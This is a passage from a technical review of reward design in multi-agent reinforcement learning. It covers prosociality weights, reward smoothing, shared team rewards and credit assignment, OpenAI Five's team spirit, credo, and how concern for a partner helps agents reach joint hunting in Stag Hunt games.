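Adding other agents' rewards can also slow learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that when an agent has little influence over what the others earn, their rewards mostly add variance to its reward signal. The agent then needs more experience to work out which of its actions mattered.

### Smoothing rewards over time

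At most steps in Harvest or Cleanup nobody near the agent eats anything, so r and r′ are both zero and the reward angle is undefined. When one agent eats and the others don't, the angle is 0° for that agent, and a step later it may be 90°. A group that took perfect turns would look selfish and altruistic by turns. McKee and colleagues therefore compute the angle on smoothed rewards, using a running total that Hughes and colleagues had introduced:

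e_t = γλ·e_{t−1} + r_t

Here e_t is an agent's smoothed reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ controls how fast old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.95, an apple counts for 1 when the agent eats it, 0.60 ten steps later and 0.08 after fifty. The linear and angle forms add rewards up, so they don't need smoothing, and Madhushani and colleagues leave it out.

Smoothed rewards reflect only the past, which misleads agents in Cleanup. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that has been cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner. Mohamed and colleagues observed this problem in agents with another kind of social preference, a reward penalty for inequality. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, these agents stopped eating apples entirely. The reward-angle penalty compares the same smoothed rewards, so it presumably carries the same risk.

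To fix this, the researchers added an estimate of what each agent would earn from its current position. This worked when every agent could see the whole map. When each saw only a 15-by-15 window, cooperation among the inequality-averse agents collapsed, and removing the estimate partly restored it.

Smoothing can also unintentionally increase the weight on others. Mohamed and colleagues add a weighted total of the others' smoothed rewards to the agent's unsmoothed reward. With γλ at 0.95, each apple a neighbour eats is counted again at every later step, by a shrinking amount, for a total of about 20. A weight of 0.05 on smoothed rewards is roughly equivalent to a weight of 1 on raw ones, so the same weight in two papers can represent very different amounts of concern.

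### Scaling

The size of the rewards affects how an algorithm learns even when it doesn't change the best policy. The angle form gives larger rewards at 45° than the linear form, so populations with identical preferences could learn at different speeds under the two forms. Madhushani and colleagues handled differences between their games with PopArt, which adjusts learning to the scale of the rewards.

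Mohamed and colleagues trained a control agent whose extra reward term used only its own reward, to test whether gains came from concern for others or merely from a larger reward signal. In their Harvest game, a control that ignored other agents scored highest on Nash welfare, which is higher when the total reward is larger and more evenly split. Without such a control, a designer could easily mistake an improvement from rescaling the reward for an effect of social preferences.

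Their version of the angle form also adds the weighted angle term to the agent's ordinary reward instead of replacing that reward, so the agent's own reward always counts. Ignoring smoothing, if the angle term has a weight of 1 and the nominal angle is 45°, the agent's own reward gets a total weight of 1.71 and the others' reward gets 0.71. An agent with an angle of 22.5° would weigh the two rewards in the same ratio.

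The scale of rewards also matters when agents differ. Demir and colleagues give a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence she receives. If she defects while the other cooperates, she gets 5 years and he gets 3. Judged by raw rewards, she looks disadvantaged, although this is her best possible result and his worst. They rescale each agent's smoothed reward by subtracting its lowest value so far and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest values so far. Applied directly to the sentences, this gives her 1 and him 0.

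Negative rewards also cause a problem. An ordinary arctangent gives rewards of −1 and −3 the same angle as 1 and 3, so a group in which everyone has just been fined can look the same as one in which everyone is eating. A two-argument arctangent takes the signs into account, but the observed angle can then fall outside the range from 0° to 90°.

### Choosing w

The penalty needs a value of w as well as a target. McKee and colleagues chose w by training populations of 20 agents, all with a 90° target, and picking the value with the highest collective return. This was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup, and they used these values for every other angle. *SocialJax* followed the same procedure, tuning w at 90° and then varying the angle.

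This favours 90° in comparisons between angles, because only the 90° agents have a weight chosen for them. *SocialJax* concludes that collective return increases with the angle, but in its open Harvest game the return fell from 79.7 at 0° to 68.3 at 45° before rising to 254.5 at 90°. Agents can meet a 45° target by depleting the resource equally, so the formula probably causes some of that pattern, but measuring how much would require a separate sweep at each angle.

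Weights tuned on a few runs can fail on new ones. Mohamed and colleagues chose weights on three random seeds, then trained fresh agents on eight others. In Escape Room, some agents must take a penalty to pull a lever so that others can leave. One version of their angle agent was given a weak weight because that was enough on the tuning seeds, but on the new seeds it reached only about half the best possible return.

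### Negative angles for competitors

The angle form can represent competitive agents directly. Madhushani and colleagues used an angle of −15° for theirs, which gives an effective reward of 0.97r − 0.26r′. An agent earning 1 then has an effective reward of 0.19 when the others average 3 and −0.59 when they average 6. The linear form can express the same preference only with a negative α, about −0.37.

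McKee and colleagues and *SocialJax* restrict their target angles to the range from 0° to 90°. A target below 0° wouldn't change behaviour in a game where all rewards are zero or positive, because the observed angle can't go below 0° there. An agent with a −15° target would receive the same penalty as an agent with a 0° target, plus a constant, so it would learn the same behaviour. A negative target could change behaviour only where rewards can be negative, for instance through fines.

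The same limit applies when researchers use the angle to measure behaviour. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) computes an angle from the average speeds of a vehicle and a pedestrian. These speeds are always positive, so the measured angle lies between 0° and 90° however aggressively the vehicle or pedestrian behaves.

### Seeing what the others earn

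All three formulas assume that r′ is known. It is easy to obtain in a simulator, but Mohamed and colleagues point out that there is no reason for cars from different manufacturers to report their objectives to each other. Demir and colleagues similarly criticize methods that need constant access to every agent's reward. Their method instead uses feedback from each agent's local surroundings, and they report that it performs on par with global access.

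Mohamed and colleagues have each agent learn a model of its own reward, then use that model to estimate another agent's reward from what it sees that agent do. If an agent has learned that eating an apple gives a reward of 1, it estimates that a neighbour who eats an apple also receives 1. The social preference formula stays the same, except that this estimate replaces the true reward. In Escape Room and Cleanup, the best agents trained this way matched agents that saw the true rewards. In Harvest they did worse, which the researchers attribute partly to the fining beam, whose large penalty dominated what the reward model learned.

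The method still requires each agent to receive the others' observations and actions during training. It also assumes that others value things as the agent does. When two of the five agents in Cleanup valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, the rest still assumed they valued it at 1. Collective return was similar to that of agents given the true rewards, but neither kind of agent learned to leave more apples for those who valued them more.

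## Giving every agent the full team reward

The formulas above let a designer set how much each agent values the others' rewards. A designer who controls every agent can instead give them all the same team reward, usually the sum or the average of everyone's extrinsic rewards. This removes conflicts of interest, because no agent can gain at another's expense. The agents still have to learn what to do together, and sharing a reward makes that harder.

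### What sharing does to the three small games

This table gives the average of the two players' payoffs in each game introduced earlier. Under a team reward, both players receive this average.

| Choices | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 2.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, one player's best outcome is the other's worst. With the team reward, both players rank mutual cooperation first, a lone defection by either player second, and mutual defection last. For a pair, the team reward is the same as the equal weighting described earlier, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. A weight well short of full sharing can be enough to remove the dilemma, but full sharing removes it without anyone having to calculate that weight.

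Sharing the full team reward still leaves a coordination problem in the other two games. When all players receive the same reward, the outcome with the highest team reward is an equilibrium, since nobody can gain by leaving it, but worse equilibria can exist too. In the Stag Hunt, one of these is for both players to forage, because they get 1 each and would both drop to −1 if one of them started to hunt alone. Chicken has two best outcomes, worth 3.5 each, and the players have to settle who stands firm and who gives way. Cleanup has the same problem on a larger scale, because players who all want as many apples as possible still have to decide who cleans the river.

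### The cost of learning from a shared number

A team reward depends on what everyone did, so a high reward is weak evidence that any one agent acted well. Working out whose actions produced the reward is the credit assignment problem. *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnell and Ng, 2005) studies it in a very simple setting. Each of n agents chooses once between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other 0, and must learn which is better. No agent affects another's reward, so an agent that sees its own reward can find the right action in one try. An agent that sees only the total has to detect a difference of 1 in a sum that also varies with the other agents' choices.

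Suppose the k other agents still choose at random. Each adds 0 or 1 to the total with equal probability, which has a variance of 1/4, so together they add a variance of k/4. If the agent tries each action m times and compares the average totals, the difference between the averages has a variance of k/(2m). The true gap of 1 is twice the standard deviation of this difference when m = 2k.

| Other agents | Standard deviation of their total | Tries needed of each action |
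|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 100 | 5 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 20,000 |

Using the average instead of the sum doesn't help, because it shrinks the gap and the noise by the same factor.

This calculation describes one simple way of learning. A cleverer method could learn more from the same data, but Bagnell and Ng proved that the improvement is limited. With n agents, the total can take only n+1 different values, so one trial reveals very little about n separate unknowns. For some games of this kind, any method that sees only the total needs at least (0.32n − 1.39)/ln(n+1) trials to get within 0.05 of the best average reward. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights, where one trial is a day of traffic, they estimate that learning could take on the order of 100,000 days. That estimate leaves out the logarithm, and the full formula gives a minimum of about 2,780 days, or more than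 seven years.

When agents can see their local rewards, the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. The proof assumes that each agent directly influences only a limited number of neighbours, that the designer knows who those neighbours are, and that the agents explore enough to try every local situation. It also relies on building a model of the whole system and solving it offline, which takes a lot of computation.

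Bagnell and Ng also tested a simpler algorithm on a simulated computer network, where a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed and the agents decide which machines to reboot. With the global reward, the number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. With rewards from each agent's neighbourhood, it stayed about the same even with more than 100 agents, but the local version isn't guaranteed to find the best cooperative solution. This is a serious weakness in a social dilemma, because an agent that learns only from nearby rewards has no reason to avoid harm further away.

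### Lazy agents and value decomposition

The two obvious ways to train a team on a shared reward are to let each agent learn from it independently or to have a single program choose everyone's actions. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found both unsatisfactory on a set of two-player tasks.

Independent learners receive what Sunehag and colleagues call spurious rewards. In their experiments, agents saw only a few squares around themselves. If a teammate scored out of sight, an agent received a reward for whatever it was doing and learned to do more of it.

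The single program avoids this but has to consider every combination of the agents' actions. With eight actions per agent, two agents have 64 combinations and five have 32,768. It also tends to produce a lazy agent, which does almost nothing while the other does the work. Sunehag and colleagues explain this with a two-player football team that learns from the number of goals. Once one player becomes the better scorer, a shot by the other is usually worse for the team, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves. The team's reward may still be rising while this happens.

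Value decomposition addresses the problem of assigning credit when agents share a team reward. Each agent has its own network, which estimates the value of each action (the return expected to follow it) from that agent's observations alone. During training, the program adds up the agents' values and adjusts all the networks so that the sum predicts the team's return. No agent receives an individual reward. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes the method as, in effect, assigning credit according to how well each agent's situation and action predict the team's return. After training, each agent can act alone by choosing the action its own network values most, because that also gives the highest sum.

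In Fetch, one of the tasks, two agents carry items across a map, and the team earns 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a delivery. Sunehag and colleagues plotted the learned values and found that each agent's value mostly rose before its own pick-ups and deliveries, although the rewards went to the whole team. They ran every method ten times on each of seven tasks, for 50,000 episodes, and those with value decomposition did much better on average than independent learning or central control.

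Value decomposition didn't always prevent laziness. On the Fetch map with a single narrow corridor, where the two agents get in each other's way, one agent still became lazy unless both used the same network weights. Shared weights prevent laziness because whatever one agent learns, the other learns too. Agents with shared weights can still take different roles if they also receive a label identifying each one, and this version learned the corridor map perfectly. Sharing weights caused problems in Checkers, a task where one player's apples were worth ten times as much as the other's.

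A sum of individual values also fails to represent some games. In the Stag Hunt above, the pair's total is 4 if both hunt, 2 if both forage and −2 if they choose differently. If that total were the sum of a fixed value for each player's choice, the two matching outcomes would add up to the same amount as the two mismatched ones, but they add up to 6 and −4. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) lists later methods such as QMIX, which combines the individual values nonlinearly. These methods still assume that the team does best when each agent takes the action that looks best to it individually.

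An older remedy, the difference reward, gives each agent the amount by which its action changed the team's total reward. Sunehag and colleagues note that agents learn easily from such a reward, but that a designer may not know enough about the whole system to compute it.

### From competition to cooperation in Pong

A designer can also share only part of the reward. In an early test, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two independent agents to play Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle to hit a ball back to the other. A player who missed the ball always got −1. The researchers varied the reward for scoring, ρ, from +1, as in ordinary Pong, to −1, which gives both players the same penalty whenever the ball goes out. They trained each pair for 50 periods of 250,000 steps and then had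 it play ten games.

| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle hits per point | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.31 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 | 393 |

When ρ is negative, both players lose reward whenever either one scores, so both have a reason to keep the ball in play. But at −0.25 and −0.5, rallies were still no longer than in ordinary competition. Long rallies appeared only at −0.75 and −1, where the agents sometimes moved to the edge of the screen and hit the ball straight back and forth. They didn't always find this strategy, and the standard deviations at these two settings, 535 and 543 hits, are about as large as the means. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that their algorithm's tendency to overestimate future rewards may have delayed cooperation, and that a more accurate algorithm might produce it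 with less sharing.

When ρ was zero or below, the agents could never gain anything by playing, so they also learned not to serve. The ball came back into play only when the random actions built into the test happened to launch it. When all agents share a team reward, they all have an incentive to exploit any loophole in it.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five is the best-known system to raise the degree of sharing during training. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's bases. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) define a setting called team spirit, written τ. A hero's reward is

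(1−τ) × its own reward + τ × the average reward of all five heroes

Because the average includes the hero itself, each τ corresponds to a smaller prosociality weight α:

| Team spirit (τ) | Weight on own reward | Weight on each teammate | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Berner and colleagues wanted the heroes to eventually play for the team, with τ at 1, but found that starting lower reduced the variance of the learning signal. While a hero is still learning to fight, its teammates' rewards obscure whether its own attack worked. OpenAI Five therefore started with τ at 0.3, which rose to 1.0 over the course of training. An earlier OpenAI post (2018) describes a rise from 0 to 1, so the schedule apparently changed.

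The final system beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. OpenAI then trained a second system from scratch, called Rerun, with a simpler schedule. Its team spirit stayed at 0.3 for 13 days and then rose to 0.8 over a day or two. OpenAI planned to raise it to 1.0, which is full sharing, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's skill level before then.

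It is hard to say how much of this success came from team spirit. OpenAI also changed the learning rate, the time horizon and the amount of random exploration during Rerun, and the agents would have improved with more training anyway. OpenAI Five also avoided some of the problems of ordinary team learning. All five heroes used copies of the same network, and they saw nearly the same information because teammates in Dota 2 share what they can see. This removed most of the hidden events that confused the independent learners in Sunehag and colleagues' tasks. OpenAI also gave frequent rewards for things like gold and damage, so a hero didn't have to learn everything from the final result.

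### Credo: agents with several loyalties

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, studied populations that contain smaller teams. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole population's average reward. The three weights add up to 1 and are called the agent's credo. An agent with credo (1, 0, 0) is selfish, and one with (0, 0, 1) receives the full team reward, with the whole population as the team.

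The first experiment was a Prisoner's Dilemma with 25 agents in five teams of five. In each round, every agent met a partner, knew only the partner's team, and could give up a reward of c so that the partner gained b. Agents that received the full system reward learned to cooperate with everyone, so a group of 25 can learn from a shared reward when the choice is simple.

The more surprising result came from agents that cared only about their own team. In theory, such an agent gains by cooperating, without knowing who its next partner is, only if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b+c), which is one in three for a cost c of 1 and a benefit b of 5. When the actual chance was one in five, almost all the agents learned to cooperate anyway, even with members of other teams. Across nine combinations of cost and pairing, defection was the better choice in theory in eight, but these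 agents learned to cooperate in five. Radke and colleagues suspect that the steady rewards from teammates taught the agents a general habit of cooperating. An agent could still earn more by defecting against other teams, so it is unclear whether the habit would last if training continued much longer.

They then trained six agents in Cleanup, in three teams of two, and did eight runs for each of 21 credos. The table shows four of these credos. The last column describes a single run that the researchers chose to represent the most common behaviour.

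| Weights (self, team, system) | Mean reward per agent | Typical division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 230.3 | Four clean, two pick over 700 apples each |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 305.5 | Two clean, four pick about 600 each |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 249.8 | Fewer than two clean full-time, four pick just over 400 each |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 299.4 | Two clean, four pick about 600 each |

Fully selfish agents did worst of all 21. Agents with the full system reward also did badly, earning about a quarter less than agents that put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward. The system reward is the average of what everyone earns, so the policy that maximises it also maximises the collective return, but the agents didn't find that policy. With four of them cleaning, the two pickers brought in a steady reward for everyone, and a cleaner had little to gain by going to the orchard.

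The small weight on own reward helps because it makes an apple worth more to the agent that eats it than to the others. Under the full system reward, each apple is worth 1/6 to every agent. With weights of 0.2 on self and 0.8 on the system, an agent's own apple is worth 0.33 to it and anyone else's is worth 0.13. Two of the four cleaners then learned to pick apples, and the other two still received enough reward from the pickers' apples to keep cleaning. Radke and colleagues attribute the failure of full sharing to credit assignment, which gets harder as more agents share a reward.

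Teams had a similar effect. With a weight of 0.8 on a team of two, a cleaner could easily connect its work with its partner's apples, and two of the three teams settled on one cleaner and one picker. At 0.6, the incentive to pick apples was stronger, and only one team divided the work this way.

Four agents picking 600 apples each would give the group an average of 400, well above the reported 305.5 and 299.4, so some of the eight runs probably did much worse than the typical one. Radke and colleagues also measured equality after the rewards had been shared, which makes full sharing perfectly equal by definition, even though four of the six agents picked almost no apples. The distinction between rewards before and after sharing matters in any population of equally altruistic agents, because their extrinsic earnings can be very uneven.

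Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020) had already found something similar. According to Radke and colleagues, the agents in that study worked on a single group task and did best when they kept some preferences of their own about how to do it. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023) builds on the credo model and proposes tuning its weights automatically during learning.

In *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to teams with several objectives that can conflict. Their algorithm gives each agent its own preferences among the objectives, so that the agents make complementary trade-offs. They prove that, under suitable conditions, such differences improve the team objective, and they report better performance in several simulated environments and a traffic-control task. None of these agents is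 selfish, so a team may benefit from giving its members different rewards even when their interests don't conflict.

### When to share everything

Full sharing is most suitable when one designer controls all the agents and the group is small. The designer needs control because every agent has to learn from everyone's rewards, which separate manufacturers may not share. Radke and colleagues point out that full sharing may also be impossible in groups that include people. A selfish newcomer could exploit agents that give its reward the same weight as their own. There is no fixed limit on group size, but the group has to be smaller when it is harder to see what each agent contributed. In the experiments above, 25 agents learned a two-action game from a shared reward, while six agents in Cleanup got stuck.

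The team's return can rise while one agent does nothing, so it is a poor measure of whether reward sharing is working. A designer can check each agent's contribution by replacing the agents one at a time with an agent that stands still. If the return hardly changes, the replaced agent was contributing little. Other signs of a problem are too many agents in a supporting role, like the four cleaners, and training time that grows in proportion to the number of agents.

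The most direct way to test whether agents are failing to learn from the full team reward is to add a small weight on each agent's own reward, as Radke and colleagues did, and compare the collective returns. The best possible group outcome already maximizes the team reward, so if the added weight raises the collective return, the agents were not learning well from the shared signal. The designer can then keep the small weight, use value decomposition, or start with mostly individual rewards and raise the shared part later, as OpenAI did.

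## Using concern for others to reach the better equilibrium in a Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt described earlier (2 each for hunting together, 1 for foraging, −3 for hunting alone), selfish agents will keep hunting together once they start, but doubt about the partner can stop them from starting. An agent that cares about its partner needs less trust to hunt, and Peysakhovich and Lerer showed that making only one of the two agents care can be enough to get both to hunt.

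### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

When a game has several equilibria, the question of which one the players will reach is called equilibrium selection. In 1988 the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished two ways one equilibrium can be better than another.

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if no player would earn more in any other equilibrium and at least one would earn less. In the Stag Hunt this is joint hunting. Risk dominance depends on how much a player loses by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. A player who abandons a joint hunt drops from 2 to 1, a loss of 1, while a player who abandons joint foraging drops from 1 to −3, a loss of 4. The product of the two players' losses is 1 for joint hunting and 16 for joint foraging. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant, so joint foraging is the safer equilibrium even though both players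 earn less.

Learning agents tend to drift towards the safe equilibrium. If one agent slightly doubts that its partner will hunt, it forages. This gives the partner a reason to doubt it, and soon both forage. Kandori, Mailath and Rob showed in 1993 that persistent small shocks can push a population into the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. People in laboratory experiments also often fail to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

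Which equilibrium the agents learn depends on where they start. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Concern for the partner works by enlarging the basin of joint hunting.

### The belief needed for hunting

Suppose an agent thinks its partner will hunt with probability p. Let h be the payoff to joint hunting, m the payoff to foraging and g the payoff to hunting alone. With a prosociality weight of α, the agent's expected effective rewards are

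hunting: p·h + (1−p)·[(1−α)g + αm]

foraging: p·[(1−α)m + αg] + (1−p)·m

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p(h−g) − (1−α)(m−g). The agent should hunt when this is positive, which means when p is above

p* = (1−α)(m−g)/(h−g)

With payoffs of 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging and −3 for hunting alone, a selfish agent does better by hunting only if its partner is more than 80% likely to hunt, as found earlier. For an agent that weighs both rewards equally (α = 0.5), the threshold is only 40%, because equal weighting changes the value of two of the four outcomes. Hunting alone now counts as −1 instead of −3, because the partner still gets 1 from foraging. Foraging while the partner hunts now counts as −1 instead of 1, because the partner gets −3.

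Joint hunting is risk-dominant when p* is below 0.5. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer states this test backwards.) Here an α of 0.375 is enough to reach that point. With an α of 0.5, p* is below 0.5 however low the payoff for hunting alone, since h is larger than m.

To see how this changes the basins of attraction, suppose each agent starts with a belief about how likely the other is to hunt, acts on it, and updates it after seeing what the other did. If both beliefs start above the agents' thresholds, both agents hunt, their beliefs rise, and they keep hunting. If both start below, they end up foraging. If every pair of starting beliefs between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that both start above their thresholds is (1−p₁*)(1−p₂*). The table gives this chance for several payoffs to hunting alone, with α = 0.5 for each prosocial agent.

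| Payoff to hunting alone | p*, selfish | p*, prosocial | Both selfish | One prosocial | Both prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 6.3% | 15.6% | 39.1% |
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 36.0% |
| −6 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 1.6% | 7.0% | 31.6% |
| −10 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.7% | 4.5% | 29.3% |

Making the hunt riskier has little effect on two prosocial agents, but a single prosocial agent helps much less as its selfish partner's threshold approaches 1.

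These figures exclude cases where one belief starts above its threshold and the other below. At a payoff of −3, such cases make up 56% of all starting points when one agent is prosocial, and their outcome depends on whose belief changes first. If both beliefs move at the same constant speed, the agents end up hunting together from 8% of starting points when both are selfish, 32% when one is prosocial and 68% when both are.

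### Why one prosocial agent can be enough

Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem covers a wider class of games, in which a forager may earn more beside a hunter than beside another forager. It assumes h > c ≥ m > g, where c is the payoff to foraging beside a hunter. They prove that the basin of joint hunting grows as either player's α increases. They also prove that a single prosocial player guarantees joint hunting, from any starting beliefs strictly between 0 and 1, if that player's α is above a threshold of at most 1. The threshold is (m−g)/(c−g).

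In the game above, c equals m, so the guarantee holds only if α is 1, which means the agent would have to ignore its own reward. The paper's experiments use an α of 0.5, at which a prosocial agent makes joint hunting more likely but not certain.

Concern has more effect when c is larger than m, because an agent that hunts alone then at least raises its partner's payoff. The general threshold is

p* = [(m−g) − α(c−g)] / (h+m−g−c)

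*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game with this structure. Two agents each choose whether to make a costly query, and the team gets its bonus only if both do. Each earns 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if neither does. If only one queries, it gets −0.10 and its partner gets 0.50. A selfish agent should query only if it is more than 90% sure its partner will. By the formula above, an agent with an α of 0.5 would need to be only 30% sure, and one with an α of 0.75 should query if there is any chance its partner will.

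One agent can influence the pair because both players prefer the same equilibrium. When a prosocial agent keeps hunting, its partner's best response is to hunt too, so a selfish partner that learns will eventually follow. The prosocial agent then gets 2 per round instead of 1, so caring about its partner has raised its own extrinsic reward. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a selfish partner's best response to a cooperator is to defect.

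This argument covers only the agents' payoffs after their behavior has settled. Compared with foraging, the prosocial agent loses 4 in each round it hunts alone and gains 1 in each round of successful joint hunting, so it needs four successful joint hunts to make up for each hunt alone.

The theorem extends to symmetric games with more than two actions, as long as every pair of actions forms a Stag Hunt of this kind.

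### Experiments with pairs and groups

Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested the matrix game, fixing h at 2 and m at 1 and varying g. The agents learned by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that follows it. Selfish pairs did badly when the penalty for hunting alone was large. Making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, and better than the constant-speed calculation above suggests. It still didn't guarantee joint hunting.

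In another experiment, five agents on a network each chose one action and played it against all their neighbours. On a star network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. On a complete network, where everyone plays everyone, a single agent had little influence, and even several prosocial agents sometimes didn't help.

The thresholds may explain why. With g at −3, a selfish agent hunts only if it expects more than 80% of its neighbours to hunt. On the complete network, each agent has four neighbours, and three of four is only 75%, so it must expect all four to hunt. One reliable hunter is only one of those four. On the star, each outer agent's only neighbour is the centre, so it will hunt if the centre hunts reliably.

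The same applies to large populations. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) analyses a Stag Hunt in which some agents cooperate whatever the others do. These agents guarantee coordination only if their share of the population exceeds the tipping point, which would be 80% for selfish agents with the payoffs above. A smaller share only makes it easier for chance fluctuations to push the population past the tipping point.

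Concern for others helped least in the weak-link game. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Any outcome where all players choose the same effort is an equilibrium, and the best one is everyone choosing 5. Coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial and A was high.

In this game an agent's extra effort is wasted unless all the others are already putting in more than it is. If the others start by choosing at random, the chance that all four choose more than 2 is about 6%. A selfish agent would then need A to be above 16 to go from 2 to 3. An agent that gives equal weight to its own reward and the group average would still need A to be above 9.6, because it can't improve the result by itself.

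### Four games that unfold over time

The next experiments used two-player games in which cooperating takes a sequence of actions. One of these, Harvest, has little in common with the five-agent commons game of the same name.

| Game | Safe behaviour | Risky behaviour | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Stag Hunt | Pick plants for 1 point each | Step on the stag together for 5 points each | An agent that meets the stag alone pays a penalty |
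| Harvest | Pick a young plant for 1 point | Wait for it to mature, when picking it gives both players 2 points | The partner picks it young |
| Escalation | Leave the path early | Keep stepping together onto lit squares, for 1 point each per step | If the partner leaves, the other pays a penalty that grows with the streak |
| Escalation Pong | Let the rally end early | Keep the ball in play, for 1 point each per hit | If the partner misses, the other pays a penalty that grows with the rally |

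The first three games take place on a 5-by-5 grid. Escalation Pong adapts the two-player Pong environment used by Tampuu and colleagues, and its agents learned from screen pixels. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared pairs with zero, one or two prosocial agents at several levels of risk. Agents generally coordinated less when the risk was higher, and prosocial agents generally coordinated better.

In the two Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with risk and prosociality, because the agents could cooperate for slightly longer or shorter periods. In Harvest and the Markov Stag Hunt, pairs ended up either always cooperating or never cooperating.

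A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt. In Harvest, agents that move at random often pick up mature plants by accident, so they soon experience the benefit of waiting. If one agent learns to wait, the other can easily learn to do so too.

In the Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent, and the pair discovers joint hunting only if the other agent happens to step on the stag at the same time. Usually the chased agent meets the stag alone and learns to avoid it, even if that agent is prosocial. When both agents are prosocial, each has another reason to join in, because doing so spares its partner the penalty.

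A rough calculation shows why agents struggle to learn to hunt the stag together. If both agents stood on random squares, an agent on the stag's square would find its partner there only 1 time in 25. A selfish agent would then lose reward on average by meeting the stag if the penalty for meeting it alone were above about 0.2. For an agent with an α of 0.5, the threshold would be about 0.4. In another version, the stag ran away from the agents, and they never learned to hunt it because they were so unlikely to reach it together by chance.

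Random exploration can therefore matter as much as the payoffs of the two equilibria. In Harvest, changing how long plants stay young affects what agents earn by acting at random, and so which equilibrium they find, even though it doesn't affect what they earn by always waiting or always rushing.

### When a prosocial agent loses out

The argument for making one agent prosocial depends on its partner being able to learn. Suppose the partner hunts half the time and never changes. An agent with an α of 0.5 will hunt, since 50% is above its threshold of 40%, and will earn −0.5 per round on average instead of the 1 it would get by foraging. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore advise playing selfishly against a partner that doesn't adapt enough.

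Another drawback is that others' rewards add noise to an agent's learning signal, as described earlier. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that if part of the game is not a Stag Hunt, concern for others may create new equilibria that are worse for the prosocial agent. A designer who doesn't know the payoffs in advance may struggle to tell whether this risk applies.

### Reward randomisation and other routes

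Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, look for the same equilibrium by temporarily changing the game's payoffs. They first show how unlikely selfish agents are to find it. Under policy gradient, an agent becomes more likely to hunt only when its partner's probability of hunting is above p*, so the agents can reach joint hunting only if at least one of them starts above p*. If the starting probabilities are drawn uniformly, the chance of reaching joint hunting is at most 1 − p*², which is 36% for a p* of 0.8.

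With payoffs of 4 for joint hunting, 3 for foraging beside a hunter, 1 for joint foraging and −100 for hunting alone, that upper limit falls to about 2%. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, showed the same trend. It rarely found joint hunting, and did so less often as the penalty for hunting alone grew.

Reward randomisation has four steps:

1. Draw several sets of payoffs at random.
2. Train a separate pair of agents on each set.
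3. Test every pair in the original game and keep the best.
4. Train that pair further in the original game.

Some of the random payoffs make hunting attractive whatever the partner does. A pair that learns to hunt under those payoffs will keep hunting in the original game, because hunting together is an equilibrium there too. Tang and colleagues prove that the chance of failure shrinks quickly with the number of payoff sets, however dangerous the original game is. Training with five sets succeeds about nine times in ten. Restarting ordinary training in the game with a payoff of −100 would take well over 100 attempts to match that success rate.

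Tang and colleagues describe Peysakhovich and Lerer's reward sharing as a special case of their own method, reward randomisation, and argue that it is not enough in more complex games. One of their tests was Monster-Hunt, which is similar to the Markov Stag Hunt. In Monster-Hunt, an agent that meets the monster alone loses 2 points, while two agents that meet it together gain 5 each. Reward randomisation consistently reached a much higher payoff than training with a shared reward, although they ran only three seeds of each experiment.

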